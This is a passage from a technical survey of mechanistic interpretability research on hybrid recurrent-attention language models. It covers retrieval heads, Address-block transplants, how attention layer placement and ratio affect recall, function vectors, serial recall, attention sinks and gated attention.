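Without layers 16–18 (the Address block), attention layer 19 hardly attends to the right entry. Attention layers 23 and 27 can still find the value, because the recurrent layers after layer 19 carry a weaker signal of what the question asked. When the Address block is intact, its stronger signal dominates and all three attention layers follow it. After a transplant, they therefore follow the donor's signal, even though the later recurrent layers still carry traces of the host's question.

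Accuracy is also too coarse to show the full effect of removing the Address block. Zeng and colleagues compared the logit of the correct value with that of another value from the dictionary, and found that the removal reduced the average gap from 23.8 to 11.6. A gap of 11.6 still makes the correct value about 100,000 times as likely as the other, so the model's top answer stays the same. When each value comes before its key, the backup is less reliable and accuracy falls to 0.76.

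Smaller models have less backup for the Address block. Removing it cuts accuracy on the basic format to 0.13 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to 0.00 in Granite 4.0 1B.

Researchers had already seen this kind of compensation in other language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes one attention layer making up for the removal of another, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that models often compensate for a removed head, though imperfectly. In Qwen3.5-9B, both recurrent and attention layers take part in the compensation.

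Ablation could therefore miss retrieval heads in a hybrid. Masking the heads at layer 19 might do little harm even if they normally do most of the lookup, because layers 23 and 27 could take over. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would then wrongly conclude that those heads aren't retrieval heads.

### Moving the block between Qwen and Granite

Zeng and colleagues then tested whether the two families build the query in compatible ways. The models represent text differently, so the researchers fitted linear maps that translate one model's activations into the other's. They did not change either model's weights, but the maps are new trained components.

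In one test they transplanted only the donor's Address output. In the other they replaced the receiver's Address block with the donor's, which then processed the receiver's text. They compared this replacement with removing the block, replacing it with a linear map, and inserting the donor's block with its recurrent mechanism switched off. The table shows how often each output transplant redirected the answer, followed by accuracy after each replacement.

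| Donor → receiver | Output transplant | Block removed | Linear map | Donor block, recurrence off | Donor block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.8B → Granite 1B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Granite 1B → Qwen 0.8B | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 9B → Granite 7B | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Granite 7B → Qwen 9B | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

In three of the four directions, the borrowed block restores most of the receiver's accuracy. The controls show that the recurrent mechanism is necessary and that the translation maps alone are not enough. But no control used another of the donor's recurrent blocks, so it isn't clear how much the result depends on choosing the Address block. Any block that can carry a recent word forward by a few tokens might help.

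In the larger pair, Granite 4.0 7B has two readers, layers 25 and 35, each with its own Address block. Transplanting only the first block's output between two Granite prompts moved layer 25's attention to the donor's entry but changed the answer in at most 6% of cases, because layer 35 still followed the host's question. Transplanting both outputs worked on 90% to 100% of pairs, depending on the format. For the swap into Granite, Zeng and colleagues therefore replaced both blocks with the one from Qwen.

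The reverse swap was much less successful. They ran Granite's two blocks one after the other inside Qwen3.5-9B, without the attention layer that normally separates them, and decoded the answer right after layer 19 so that later layers could not compensate. Granite's blocks raised accuracy from 0.35 to 0.46, only about a quarter of the possible recovery, since an intact Qwen scores 0.75 when decoded at the same point. The missing attention layer may partly explain the weaker result.

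### Several Address blocks in the 27B and 35B models

Zeng and colleagues repeated the removal and transplant tests on six Qwen3.5 models. The scores appear to be averages over the three prompt formats.

| Model | Address blocks | Attention layers they steer | Accuracy after removal | Transplant success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 15, 19, 23 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 2B | 1 | 15, 19, 23 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
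| 4B | 1 | 19, 23, 27 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 9B | 1 | 19, 23, 27 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 27B | 5 | 39, 43, 51, 59 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 35B-A3B | 3 | 27, 31, 35 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

In models with up to 9B parameters, one block steers all three readers because the first reader influences the queries of the later ones. In the two largest models, different blocks steer different readers, so redirecting the answer requires transplanting several blocks together. In the 27B model, for example, transplanting three blocks steers layers 39 and 43, but steering layers 51 and 59 as well requires transplanting two more.

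Removing all five blocks from the 27B model leaves accuracy at 1.00, while removing three from the 35B model cuts it to 0.34. The 35B model is a mixture of experts that uses only 3 billion parameters per token, which may explain why it has less backup than its total size suggests. With only one large model of each type, we can't separate the effect of size from the effect of this design. The results do suggest that ablating one layer or block at a time will reveal less as hybrids grow.

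The row for the 0.8B model agrees with results on ordinary benchmarks. Borobia and colleagues removed layers from that model one at a time, and removing attention layer 15 caused the largest average drop on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, where answering can depend on retrieving an option from the prompt. They also removed the layer's feed-forward part, so the attention heads may not account for the whole drop.

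### What this changes for induction

When an induction head continues A B C A, the last position already holds A, so the head has its search term. The dictionary prompts end in a formatting mark, so the model has to bring "mango" to the last position before a head can match anything. The Address block performs this step. The attention layer still does the lookup, using a search term supplied by recurrent layers.

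The experiments don't show which layers label "wood" as the value of "mango". The first block isn't needed, since a map that treats every token separately can replace it. Removing layers 16–18 barely affects the reader's keys, so the labelling probably happens between those two blocks, and it could be in either kind of layer. The experiments also don't show that ordinary induction needs an Address block. A simple test would be to remove layers 16–18 with a prompt that ends with the key, so that the last token is the search term. If the reader still found the right entry, the block would matter only when the search term is somewhere else.

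Kale and colleagues provide better evidence about heads than Zeng and colleagues, who locate the lookup mainly by layer. In Nemotron-H, Kale and colleagues recorded how a transplanted key changed the output of eight of the 32 heads in the main lookup layer, then added only those changes to a normal run. This reproduced nearly all of the transplant's effect, while eight heads in Granite-4.0-H-Micro reproduced 69% to 75%. Giving the heads their outputs from the donor prompt instead removed most of the effect, which shows that they were looking up the key in the host prompt's own facts. This is close to what a retrieval head does, but recurrent layers supplied the search term.

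Recurrent layers can do a little of the lookup too. In four of seven hybrids, Kale and colleagues changed a fact in the memory of the recurrent layers that come after the last attention layer. This multiplied the odds of the new answer by 1.3 to 2.7. In normal operation, the edit didn't change which answer ranked first, because attention had already given the original answer a large lead.

The dictionary task also makes the Address block's job unusually easy. The prompt includes the start of the answer, which repeats the key, so "mango" is only two or three tokens before the end of the prompt in every format. If the short convolutions in these layers span four tokens, as Mamba's do, they could pick up the key directly. Starting the answer with "The answer is" would force the model to take the key from the question, as Variengien and Winsor did in some of their prompts. Kale and colleagues'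 questions don't name the key at all, so their results suggest that recurrent layers can also carry a search term the model had to infer.

The prompts are also very short, and every answer is one token. A model that writes several paragraphs of reasoning before it answers might have to carry the search term for thousands of tokens, or use attention to read the question again. If the answer is longer, the model could continue after the first token by ordinary induction, without using the Address block. Zeng and colleagues tested neither case, and their two model families don't include Kimi's recurrent design or Qwen3.8-Next.

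## When and where retrieval heads form in hybrids trained from scratch

Zani and colleagues switched off attention in RecurrentGemma-2B and found that retrieval depended on it. Experiments like this on released hybrids can't show why a model retrieves the way it does, because released models differ in size, training data, training recipe and layers. Any of these differences could explain, for example, why late recurrent layers contributed to retrieval in only four of the seven hybrids that Kale and colleagues tested.

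Training several designs from scratch on the same data removes most of this ambiguity, but it is only practical for models small enough to train many times. Released models occasionally come close to a matched pair. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compares Olmo 3 with Olmo Hybrid to find out where hybrids' gains come from. But a single pair can't show the effect of changing the window size, the type of recurrent layer or the position of the attention layers.

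### Seven designs trained the same way

Qiao and colleagues trained a full-attention baseline and six hybrids, each of which alternates full attention with a more efficient type of layer. Three hybrids use sliding windows of 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens. The other three use Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and Lightning Attention, a linear attention in which each head's state decays at a fixed rate. The team trained every design at four sizes, from 71 to 217 million parameters, with six amounts of data and texts of up to 16,000 tokens.

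All seven designs predicted ordinary text about equally well. To compare them at long range, Qiao and colleagues used LongPPL, a version of perplexity that counts only the tokens for which distant context matters:

$$\text{LongPPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{t \in K} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

The set $K$ contains the tokens that Llama-3.1-8B predicts well given the whole text, but to which it assigns less than a seventh as much probability given only the nearby part. In government reports averaging 13,300 tokens, about 78 tokens per report, or 0.6% of the text, met this condition.

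Early in training, the designs differed a lot on LongPPL, and the hybrid with 2,048-token windows was clearly the worst. With more training, the gaps shrank and all six hybrids approached the baseline. For models of 665 million parameters, this convergence is mostly predicted from curves fitted to smaller models, because Qiao and colleagues trained only the baseline and the 128-token hybrid at that size in this comparison.

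### Full attention supplies the distant information

Qiao and colleagues attribute the convergence to the full-attention layers that all the hybrids share. In the 217M hybrids, they limited either full attention or the other layers to roughly the last 2,048 tokens and measured LongPPL again. For recurrent layers, they did this by restarting the state so that it reflected only the previous 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. Limiting full attention raised LongPPL sharply in every hybrid, while limiting the other layers barely changed it, even with Gated DeltaNet, whose state could in principle carry information from the start of the text.

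The recurrent layers could still have been writing labels or building the query, since both usually need only nearby text, but the experiment shows that these layers bring in little information from further back. Blocking the recurrent route in Qwen3.5-4B did more damage, but that block applied at every distance, and the model has three recurrent layers for each attention layer instead of one.

Qiao and colleagues used linear probes to locate the retrieval more precisely. They hid one of eight numbers in a 16,000-token text, then trained a probe at each layer to identify the number from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. Guessing would give 12.5% accuracy. The models have 18 layers, numbered from 0, and in the hybrids the odd-numbered layers have full attention.

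| Design | Layer with the largest gain | Accuracy before and after it | Highest accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 10 | 47.7% → 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 128-token windows | 9 | 33.1% → 76.6% | 85.0% |
| 512-token windows | 9 | 28.3% → 86.2% | 87.3% |
| 2,048-token windows | 9 | 32.6% → 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Lightning Attention | 9 | 23.0% → 67.0% | 89.1% |
| Mamba-2 | 11 | 15.1% → 61.7% | 78.2% |
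| Gated DeltaNet | 9 | 27.1% → 74.4% | 77.5% |

Every hybrid made its largest gain in accuracy at a full-attention layer. After the first layer, the biggest gain at any sliding-window or recurrent layer was 5.7 points, and many lowered accuracy.

Retrieval stayed near the middle of the network when half the layers lost full attention. The matched baseline's accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.3% over layers 9 and 10, and five of the six hybrids made their largest gain at layer 9. A sparser design might behave differently, because a hybrid that alternates layers always has a full-attention layer close to the middle.

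### Following the heads through training

Qiao and colleagues identified individual retrieval heads by measuring the share of each head's attention that went from the last token of the prompt to the needle, averaged over many prompts. This is a looser test than Wu and colleagues' retrieval score, because the attention can fall on any part of the needle. Qiao and colleagues chose the two highest-scoring heads in each 217M hybrid after about 21 billion tokens of training, then used earlier checkpoints to trace how those heads had developed.

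At each checkpoint, the study measured the entropy of the head's attention, as a share of the maximum possible, when the head should have been retrieving the needle. It also measured how far the head's query and key matrices were from their final values.

In five of the hybrids, the heads became focused and their weights settled fairly early. In the hybrid with 2,048-token windows, attention stayed diffuse and the weights settled more slowly. That model also ended up with fewer heads that attended strongly to the needle.

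In a second experiment, Qiao and colleagues trained sliding-window hybrids for 4,000 steps and recorded the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights, on each head's query matrix. With 2,048-token windows, the head that later became the retrieval head received little effective training until about step 1,500. Other heads in the same model had no such delay, and with smaller windows the retrieval head began training effectively much earlier.

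Qiao and colleagues call this Large-Window Laziness. Their explanation starts from how training changes the attention score $z_{ti}$ between a position $t$ and an earlier token $i$:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial z_{ti}} = a_{ti}\,(v_i - o_t)^\top \frac{\partial s}{\partial o_t}$$

Here $s$ is a measure of the model's output and $o_t$ is the head's output before the final matrix. The gradient is proportional to the weight $a_{ti}$ that the head already gives the token. In a 16,000-token text, that weight starts at around 1/16,000, so the head needs a large and consistent benefit from the distant token before it learns to attend to it. The distant token adds little benefit if a sliding-window layer already supplies enough information to predict the next token.

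To estimate how much useful information lies outside each window, they measured how strongly Llama-3.1-8B's output depends on tokens at different distances. The influence was substantial between 512 and 2,048 tokens back and flat beyond that. A 2,048-token window therefore covers most of the dependencies that would train a retrieval head, while a 128-token window leaves many of them to full attention.

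The evidence that large windows delay these heads is good, because the models differ only in their windows. The explanation for the delay is less certain. If it is right, training on texts with more long-range dependencies should shorten the delay, but nobody seems to have tried this. The search covered only heads in full-attention layers, so it could not have found retrieval heads in other layers, and two heads per model may not represent the rest.

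Small windows may help retrieval heads form sooner than full attention in every layer does. At 217 million parameters, the hybrid with 128-token windows scored 35.3 on RULER at 16,000 tokens, while the full-attention baseline scored 25.1. At 665 million parameters, the two scored about the same.

### Short windows hold back later training on long texts

Qiao and colleagues trained on 16,000-token texts from the start, whereas developers usually begin with shorter texts and lengthen them later. Liu and colleagues found that short windows become a disadvantage in that later stage. They trained models on 50 billion tokens in 4,000-token texts, then on 5 billion tokens in 32,000-token texts. Their standard hybrids have three layers of a more efficient type for each full-attention layer. The full-attention layers have no position encoding, and leaving it out generally helps long-range retrieval.

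The table gives RULER scores at 32,000 tokens for the 1B models. Gated linear attention is the version without a delta rule.

| Cheaper layers | After short-text training | The same, with scaled attention | After long-text training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128-token sliding windows | 13.0 | 40.9 | 29.6 |
| Gated linear attention | 3.2 | 4.3 | 44.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 11.6 | 11.1 | 41.8 |

Scaled attention multiplies the attention scores in the full-attention layers by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the text's length and reaches 1.25 at 32,000 tokens. This offsets the growing competition from other tokens. With scaling, the sliding-window hybrid handled texts eight times longer than any it had trained on. After training on long texts, it performed worse than it had with scaling alone, while both linear-attention hybrids improved greatly.

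According to Liu and colleagues, most of the changes that the training made to the sliding-window hybrid did nothing for long-range retrieval, because they were in local layers that could still read only 128 tokens. The query and key matrices of these layers changed much more than those of the full-attention layers. In the linear-attention hybrids, both types of layer changed by similar amounts. The sliding-window model got much better at predicting tokens early in a text, where little context is available, but only slightly better at predicting later ones.

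Widening the windows for the second stage helped. Liu and colleagues tried sizes from 256 to 4,096 tokens, and 2,048 gave the best results in both the 376M and 776M models. Giving more weight to tokens that depend on distant context also helped. Together, the two changes made the sliding-window hybrid competitive with the Gated DeltaNet one.

Liu and colleagues also confirmed that training on short texts with smaller windows helps models handle longer texts afterwards. So a 2,048-token window can be the worst choice at first and the best later. Wider windows don't necessarily improve the retrieval heads in the second stage, though. Three local layers with 2,048-token windows can relay information across about 6,100 tokens, so the local layers might be doing more of the retrieval themselves. Tracing the heads before and after the second stage, as Qiao and colleagues did for the first, would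 show whether the heads improve or the local layers do more of the retrieval.

Sliding windows were at less of a disadvantage in the largest models. At 3 billion parameters, after training on long texts, the sliding-window hybrid scored 41.2 at 32,000 tokens, compared with 44.3 for the hybrid with Gated DeltaNet and 49.3 for the one with gated linear attention. The ranking at smaller sizes was stable across several learning rates and held when all the more efficient layers came first.

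### Which layers search and which work locally

Comparing the roles of softmax heads and recurrent layers requires a measure that applies to both. Liu and colleagues used the size of the change in a layer's output at position $t$ when the value at an earlier position $s$ changes:

$$a'_{ts} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial o_t}{\partial v_s} \right\rVert$$

This quantity equals the attention weight for ordinary attention and gives the size of the implied weight, without its sign, for linear attention. Rescaling the weights to sum to one made it possible to compute the entropy of any head and check whether the needle was among its 64 most heavily weighted tokens.

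As texts got longer, full-attention heads without position encoding spread their attention more widely, while linear-attention heads concentrated theirs more. These full-attention heads had the needle among their top 64 tokens more often than RoPE heads or heads in the layers that use less compute. Sliding-window heads almost never had it there.

The strongest evidence for this division of roles comes from restricting the recurrent layers. In the 1B Gated DeltaNet hybrid trained only on short texts, Liu and colleagues limited the recurrent layers to 4,096-token stretches and left full attention unrestricted. The RULER score at 32,000 tokens rose from 11.6 to 27.8, and adding scaled attention raised it to 38.2. Recurrent memory of the distant text had been lowering the score, probably because the state had reached conditions that did not occur in training. In the 776M version, both changes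 together raised accuracy on one needle test at 64,000 tokens from 0% to 90%.

Even so, full-attention heads can't handle long-context tasks alone. Adding random noise to sliding-window or linear-attention heads hurt performance on these tasks more than adding it to full-attention heads, just as it had with RoPE heads. Liu and colleagues conclude that a minority of heads roughly locates the distant information and the majority filters out noise. The filtering claim is unproven, because the majority could instead be writing labels or building the query. Equal amounts of added noise may also disturb one type of head more than another if their outputs differ in size.

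*The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) gives more specific evidence of what the layers without full attention contribute. It separates retrieval into carrying, which puts information about the preceding token at the position to be retrieved, and the matching and copying that follow. In hybrids of 79 and 318 million parameters, carrying was concentrated in the recurrent or sliding-window layers just before a full-attention layer, and matching and copying in that full-attention layer. This is the split induction circuit, in models trained on ordinary web text. The texts were only 1,024 tokens long, so the experiments don't test how far the matching reaches.

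The short convolution is an obvious candidate for carrying, and Qiao and colleagues removed it from their recurrent layers to isolate the effect of the state. In a 71M-parameter Gated DeltaNet hybrid, LongPPL was 19.2 with the convolution and 25.0 without it after 200 training tokens per non-embedding parameter. After 1,000 tokens per parameter, it was 11.4 with the convolution and 11.0 without it. The convolution might therefore provide labels early in training that other parts of the model can eventually learn to provide, though LongPPL alone can't confirm that.

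### Where to put the attention layers

*Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, varies the position of the attention layers in 340M hybrids and compares them with full-attention and purely linear models. Placement determined whether a hybrid could recall information from its prompt, but scores on standard language-modelling tests stayed about the same. A developer who looked only at those scores could choose a layout that fails at recall.

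The paper maps how the models differ inside, with layers along one axis and token positions along the other. Each cell shows how well a probe on the residual stream at that layer and position can read the information the model has to recall. In full-attention models, the signal disappears after the tokens that contain the information and returns where the model has to predict the answer. The model doesn't carry the answer forward through the text, because attention can look it up when needed. Whether hybrids show the same pattern depends on where the attention layer is.

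At the prediction position, the signal jumps from one layer to the next, but only in full-attention models and in hybrids that succeed at recall. A small set of attention heads accounts for the jump, both in the 340M models and in the released OLMo-Hybrid 7B. Some of these heads were identifiable only by their contribution to the answer's logits, so a survey based on attention weights would have missed them. The agreement with a 7B model is valuable because most results from controlled training have not been checked at that size.

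Other placement experiments suggest that attention works best in the middle of the network. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of combining attention with Mamba. According to Cooper and colleagues, it found that early attention layers worked worst and middle ones best. This fits the probe results from Qiao and colleagues, in which full-attention layers 1 and 3 added little and the large gains came halfway up the network. A likely reason is that earlier layers must first compute what to search for.

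On a simpler task, attention can be useful from the first attention layer. Cooper and colleagues trained eight-layer hybrids on associative recall with two-token keys, varying the number of attention layers from zero to eight. The first attention layer consistently made the answer much easier to read with a probe. Some side effects of attention also depend on where it is placed, not on a fixed depth. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, unusually large activations formed just before the one full-attention layer, whether that layer was early, in the middle or late.

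### How many attention layers recall needs

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, trained 72 models to study the ratio of linear to full-attention layers. The models used six types of linear attention, at 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, with 24, 12, 6 or 3 linear layers for each full-attention layer, or no full attention. Language-modelling results were stable across these ratios, but recall on RULER improved significantly with more full attention. They recommend between three and six linear layers per full-attention layer. They tested no mix with more full attention than three to one, so the experiment can't show how much further recall would improve.

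General benchmarks were again a poor guide to retrieval. Among the 340M Gated DeltaNet models, the one with no attention had the highest average on six common tests, 44.2%, almost the same as the Transformer's 44.4%. Better linear layers also didn't reliably make better hybrids, which is what one would expect if full attention does the long-range retrieval and the other layers mainly have to support it.

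Hybrids can improve recall even without full attention. *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) compares Mamba and sliding-window attention models with hybrids of the two at 430 million parameters. The hybrids improved recall by an average of 29.5% and commonsense reasoning by 7.3%. On short texts they did about as well as the sliding-window model, so most of the benefit came on longer texts.

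In synthetic tasks, how hybrids compare with Transformers also depends on what they have to retrieve. Hybrids learn to retrieve items from information-dense prompts with no more examples than Transformers, and sometimes fewer, and they handle longer inputs at least as well. Transformers remain better at retrieving by position. Unlike Transformers, models with state-space layers learn similar vectors for tokens that represent neighbouring positions, which may make exact positions harder to tell apart.

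The best ratio of sliding-window to full-attention layers probably changes with model size. Qiao and colleagues compared their alternating hybrid with one that has three sliding-window layers per full-attention layer. The three-to-one design had worse LongPPL in the smallest models, but the gap closed as the models grew. A 71M model has ten layers, so at three to one only two or three of them use full attention. A deep model with the same ratio has many more full-attention layers where a retrieval head could form.

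## Task-carrying heads, serial recall and attention sinks

Researchers have traced other behaviours besides retrieval to attention heads in full-attention models. Some heads represent the task that a prompt's examples illustrate, and many put most of their attention on the first token, which usually has no useful content. Fewer experiments on hybrids have looked for these patterns than for retrieval heads.

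### How researchers find a function vector

A model that continues the prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:" with "Lima" must have inferred the task from the examples, because the prompt doesn't state it. In 2024, Todd and colleagues found that a small set of heads in Transformers carries a function vector, a compact representation of such a task, at the last token of the prompt.

To find these heads, a researcher runs the model on many prompts $P_t$ for a task $t$ and averages each head's output at the last token:

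$$\bar{a}_h^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_h(p)$$

The countries differ from prompt to prompt, so they mostly average out and leave what the prompts have in common. The researcher then shuffles the answers in new prompts, so that the examples no longer show a task, and replaces one head's output with its average from the earlier prompts. Function-vector heads are those for which this replacement raises the right answer's logit most.

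Two interventions test whether the heads matter. Steering adds the averages to the same heads in a prompt without examples, so "Peru:" alone should produce "Lima". Ablation replaces each head's output with its average over all tasks, which removes whatever is specific to the current task.

### Function vectors in Zamba2 and Hymba

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) compared seven models on 33 tasks. Seventeen tasks, such as naming capitals or antonyms, rely on knowledge stored in the model. The other 16, such as recognising hate speech, require understanding a text. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives each possible answer equal weight.

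| Model | Stored knowledge: no examples → 16 | Text understanding: no examples → 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.8 → 68.0 | 33.8 → 48.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.1 → 69.6 | 27.7 → 38.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 24.2 → 72.7 | 28.7 → 37.9 |
| Hymba-1.5B (hybrid) | 23.1 → 60.4 | 32.9 → 39.6 |
| Zamba2-1.2B (hybrid) | 25.0 → 62.6 | 34.5 → 35.0 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 13.9 → 62.4 | 34.6 → 36.4 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B | 20.5 → 60.7 | 34.1 → 34.5 |

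They looked for function vectors in all of these except Gemma. In both hybrids, the top heads for stored-knowledge tasks were mostly attention heads. This is not very informative for Hymba, which runs 25 attention heads and one Mamba head side by side in every layer, so 96% of its heads are attention heads. It is much more informative for Zamba2-1.2B, because only 192 of that model's 2,560 heads (7.5%) are in attention layers.

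Steering gave similar results. On stored-knowledge tasks, steering the attention heads raised both hybrids' scores substantially, while steering the recurrent heads helped only slightly. On text-understanding tasks, steering the recurrent heads made both hybrids worse. Wang and colleagues present the steering and ablation results as graphs without printed values, so readers can compare the sizes of the effects only roughly.

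Hymba's recurrent heads still contribute. Steering both kinds of head worked better than steering attention heads alone, and removing the Mamba head in the first layer hurt stored-knowledge tasks more than removing any other single head. That head may not be specific to those tasks, though, since removing the first layer of Qwen3.5 damages nearly everything.

Steering hardly changed Mamba-2's scores, unlike those of the other models, but ablating its top heads did about as much harm as it did in the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that each of Mamba-2's heads is too small to hold much information about the task. The ablation shows that the model's performance depends on these heads, but it doesn't show what they do.

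Zamba2's recurrent layers are Mamba-2 layers. The method finds no useful function vector in a pure Mamba-2 model, even though that model learns the stored-knowledge tasks without any attention. Finding none in Zamba2's recurrent layers is therefore weak evidence that those layers don't represent the task. This doesn't affect the evidence that Zamba2's attention heads carry a usable function vector.

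Even in Transformers, the two groups of tasks depend on largely different heads. The top 10% of heads for each group overlap by 21% in Qwen2.5 and 16% in Llama, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The overlap is 31% in Hymba and 17% in Zamba2. So a head found with country-and-capital prompts may have little to do with how the same model learns to classify reviews.

### Serial recall in Transformers and recurrent models

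Serial recall is a model's tendency to continue with whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Induction heads produce it in Transformers, but researchers can test for it in any architecture because the test requires only the model's output.

*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tested four Transformers and three models with recurrent layers, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt repeats one random token at regular intervals, with other random tokens in between, and ends with that token again. On average over 5,000 prompts, all seven models gave extra probability to the tokens that had followed the earlier repetitions. Mistral favoured late repetitions and Falcon-Mamba early ones, but Transformers as a group did not differ from the models with recurrent layers in this preference.

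In the Transformers, the researchers removed the heads with the highest induction scores. Removing the top 100 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads lowered the average probability of the recalled tokens by 0.00022, roughly a quarter of its original level judging by the plots. Removing 100 random heads left that probability almost unchanged. Across the four models, removing the top-scoring heads did more harm than removing random ones in 13 of 16 comparisons. The three exceptions were in Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, with ten or fewer heads removed.

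For the recurrent layers, they ranked channels, the individual numbers in a layer's output, by

$$s_c = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left| u_c \, \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial u_c} \right|\,\right]$$

where $u_c$ is what the channel adds to the residual stream and $y$ is the token to recall. This estimates how strongly each channel affects the right answer. The table shows how much of the recall each removal destroyed. Negative numbers mean that recall improved.

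| Model | Channels removed | Highest-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 1% | 68% | −92% |
| Mamba-130M | 5% | 98% | 6% |
| Mamba-130M | 10% | 94% | 58% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 1% | 11% | 36% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 5% | 93% | 11% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 10% | 90% | 39% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 1% | −17% | 10% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 5% | 68% | 43% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 10% | 97% | 59% |

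Serial recall therefore depends disproportionately on a minority of components in both kinds of model. This doesn't show that the channels work like induction heads, because the researchers chose the heads for their attention pattern but chose the channels for their effect on the same probability they then measured. Choosing channels this way would pick out influential ones whatever they do, including ones that only pass on token identities after another part of the model has done the matching.

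Bajaj and colleagues don't claim a one-to-one equivalence. A fairer comparison would rank the Transformers' heads by the same gradient measure, or rank recurrent channels by their implied attention, allowing for the one-token delay in Mamba-130M.

The study groups RecurrentGemma with the state-space models, but RecurrentGemma also has attention layers, and every prompt fits inside their attention window. In a harder test, five three-token sequences share the same middle token, so the model has to match two tokens to choose the right continuation. RecurrentGemma usually ranked the right one first, as the Transformers did, while the two pure Mamba models were less reliable. Its attention layers may explain the difference. But removing recurrent channels destroyed most of its recall in both tests, so attention alone doesn't seem to account for that recall.

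### Why softmax produces attention sinks

The weights of a softmax head must add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. Models usually learn to put the surplus on the first token, which is then called an attention sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that this works as a volume control. If the first token's value is close to zero, the sum that the head passes to its output matrix is approximately

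$$(1 - a_{i1}) \sum_{j=2}^{i} \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - a_{i1}}\, v_j$$

The sum is a weighted average of the other tokens, and the factor in front shrinks it, so a head that puts 95% of its weight on the sink outputs almost nothing.

The first token is a convenient sink because every later token can attend to it. It needn't be a special start marker, since *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) finds the same sinks in models without one. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the circuit behind GPT-2's sink, but architectures that lack any one of the circuit's parts still form sinks. Different designs may therefore produce sinks in different ways.

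In sliding-window layers, the first token soon drops out of the window. If a window is added to a trained full-attention model, the model fails badly at that point. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) describes a simple fix, which is to keep the first four tokens visible.

Models trained with windows may use other tokens instead. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined Gemma 4 on prompts with an image between opening text and a question. With a 1,120-token image, the opening text was outside the window, and the image received 51% to 60% of the question's attention in local layers. With a 280-token image, the whole prompt fit inside the window, and the image's share fell to between 14% and 19%. Part of that drop must come from the image having a quarter as many tokens, but the opening text, now visible, received 37% to 49%.

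### Learned sink terms

OpenAI's gpt-oss gives each head a sink that isn't a token. As *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, the model adds a learned number $s_h$ to each head's softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\exp(s_h) + \sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

The sink is available in every layer, whatever the window size, and takes a share of the weight without contributing to the output. Suppose $s_h = 5$ and all 128 tokens in a window score 0. The sink then takes 54% of the weight, but a matching token with a score of 10 would still get 99%. Among 16,000 tokens that score 0, the same sink would take less than 1%, so a head in a global layer must give irrelevant tokens lower scores to keep its output small.

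Learned sinks seem to help sliding-window hybrids greatly. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says these sinks let such hybrids match or beat models with full attention in every layer. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a model that has three sliding-window layers per full-attention layer, with a learned sink in every layer. Qiao and colleagues also put one in every softmax layer of the models they used to track retrieval heads through training, so those heads never needed the first token as a sink.

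The learned term doesn't always replace the first-token sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the term absorbed most of the surplus attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. MiniMax left the term out of the final design. First-token sinks also persist in gpt-oss. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* suggests they persist because the learned sink has no value vector, so a head can't use it to add a constant to its output.

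Learned sinks can distort the retrieval score, which depends only on where a head's largest weight falls. In an ordinary Transformer, an idle head usually puts its largest weight on the first token, so it scores no hit. If a learned sink absorbs 95% of the weight instead, the largest remaining weight could fall on the needle, and the head would score a hit while contributing almost nothing. Requiring a minimum weight for a hit would avoid this.

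### Output gates

A gate lets a head turn itself down without any sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied the heads' output $Y$ by a gate computed from the current token's vector $X$:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(X W_\theta)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ keeps each gate value between 0 and 1. The comparison of variants used mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters and full attention in every layer.

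| Gate | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| Separate value for each number in a head's output | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| One value per head | 7.3% | 5.79 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.80 |
| Applied to the values before attention | 29.7% | 5.82 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 5.92 |
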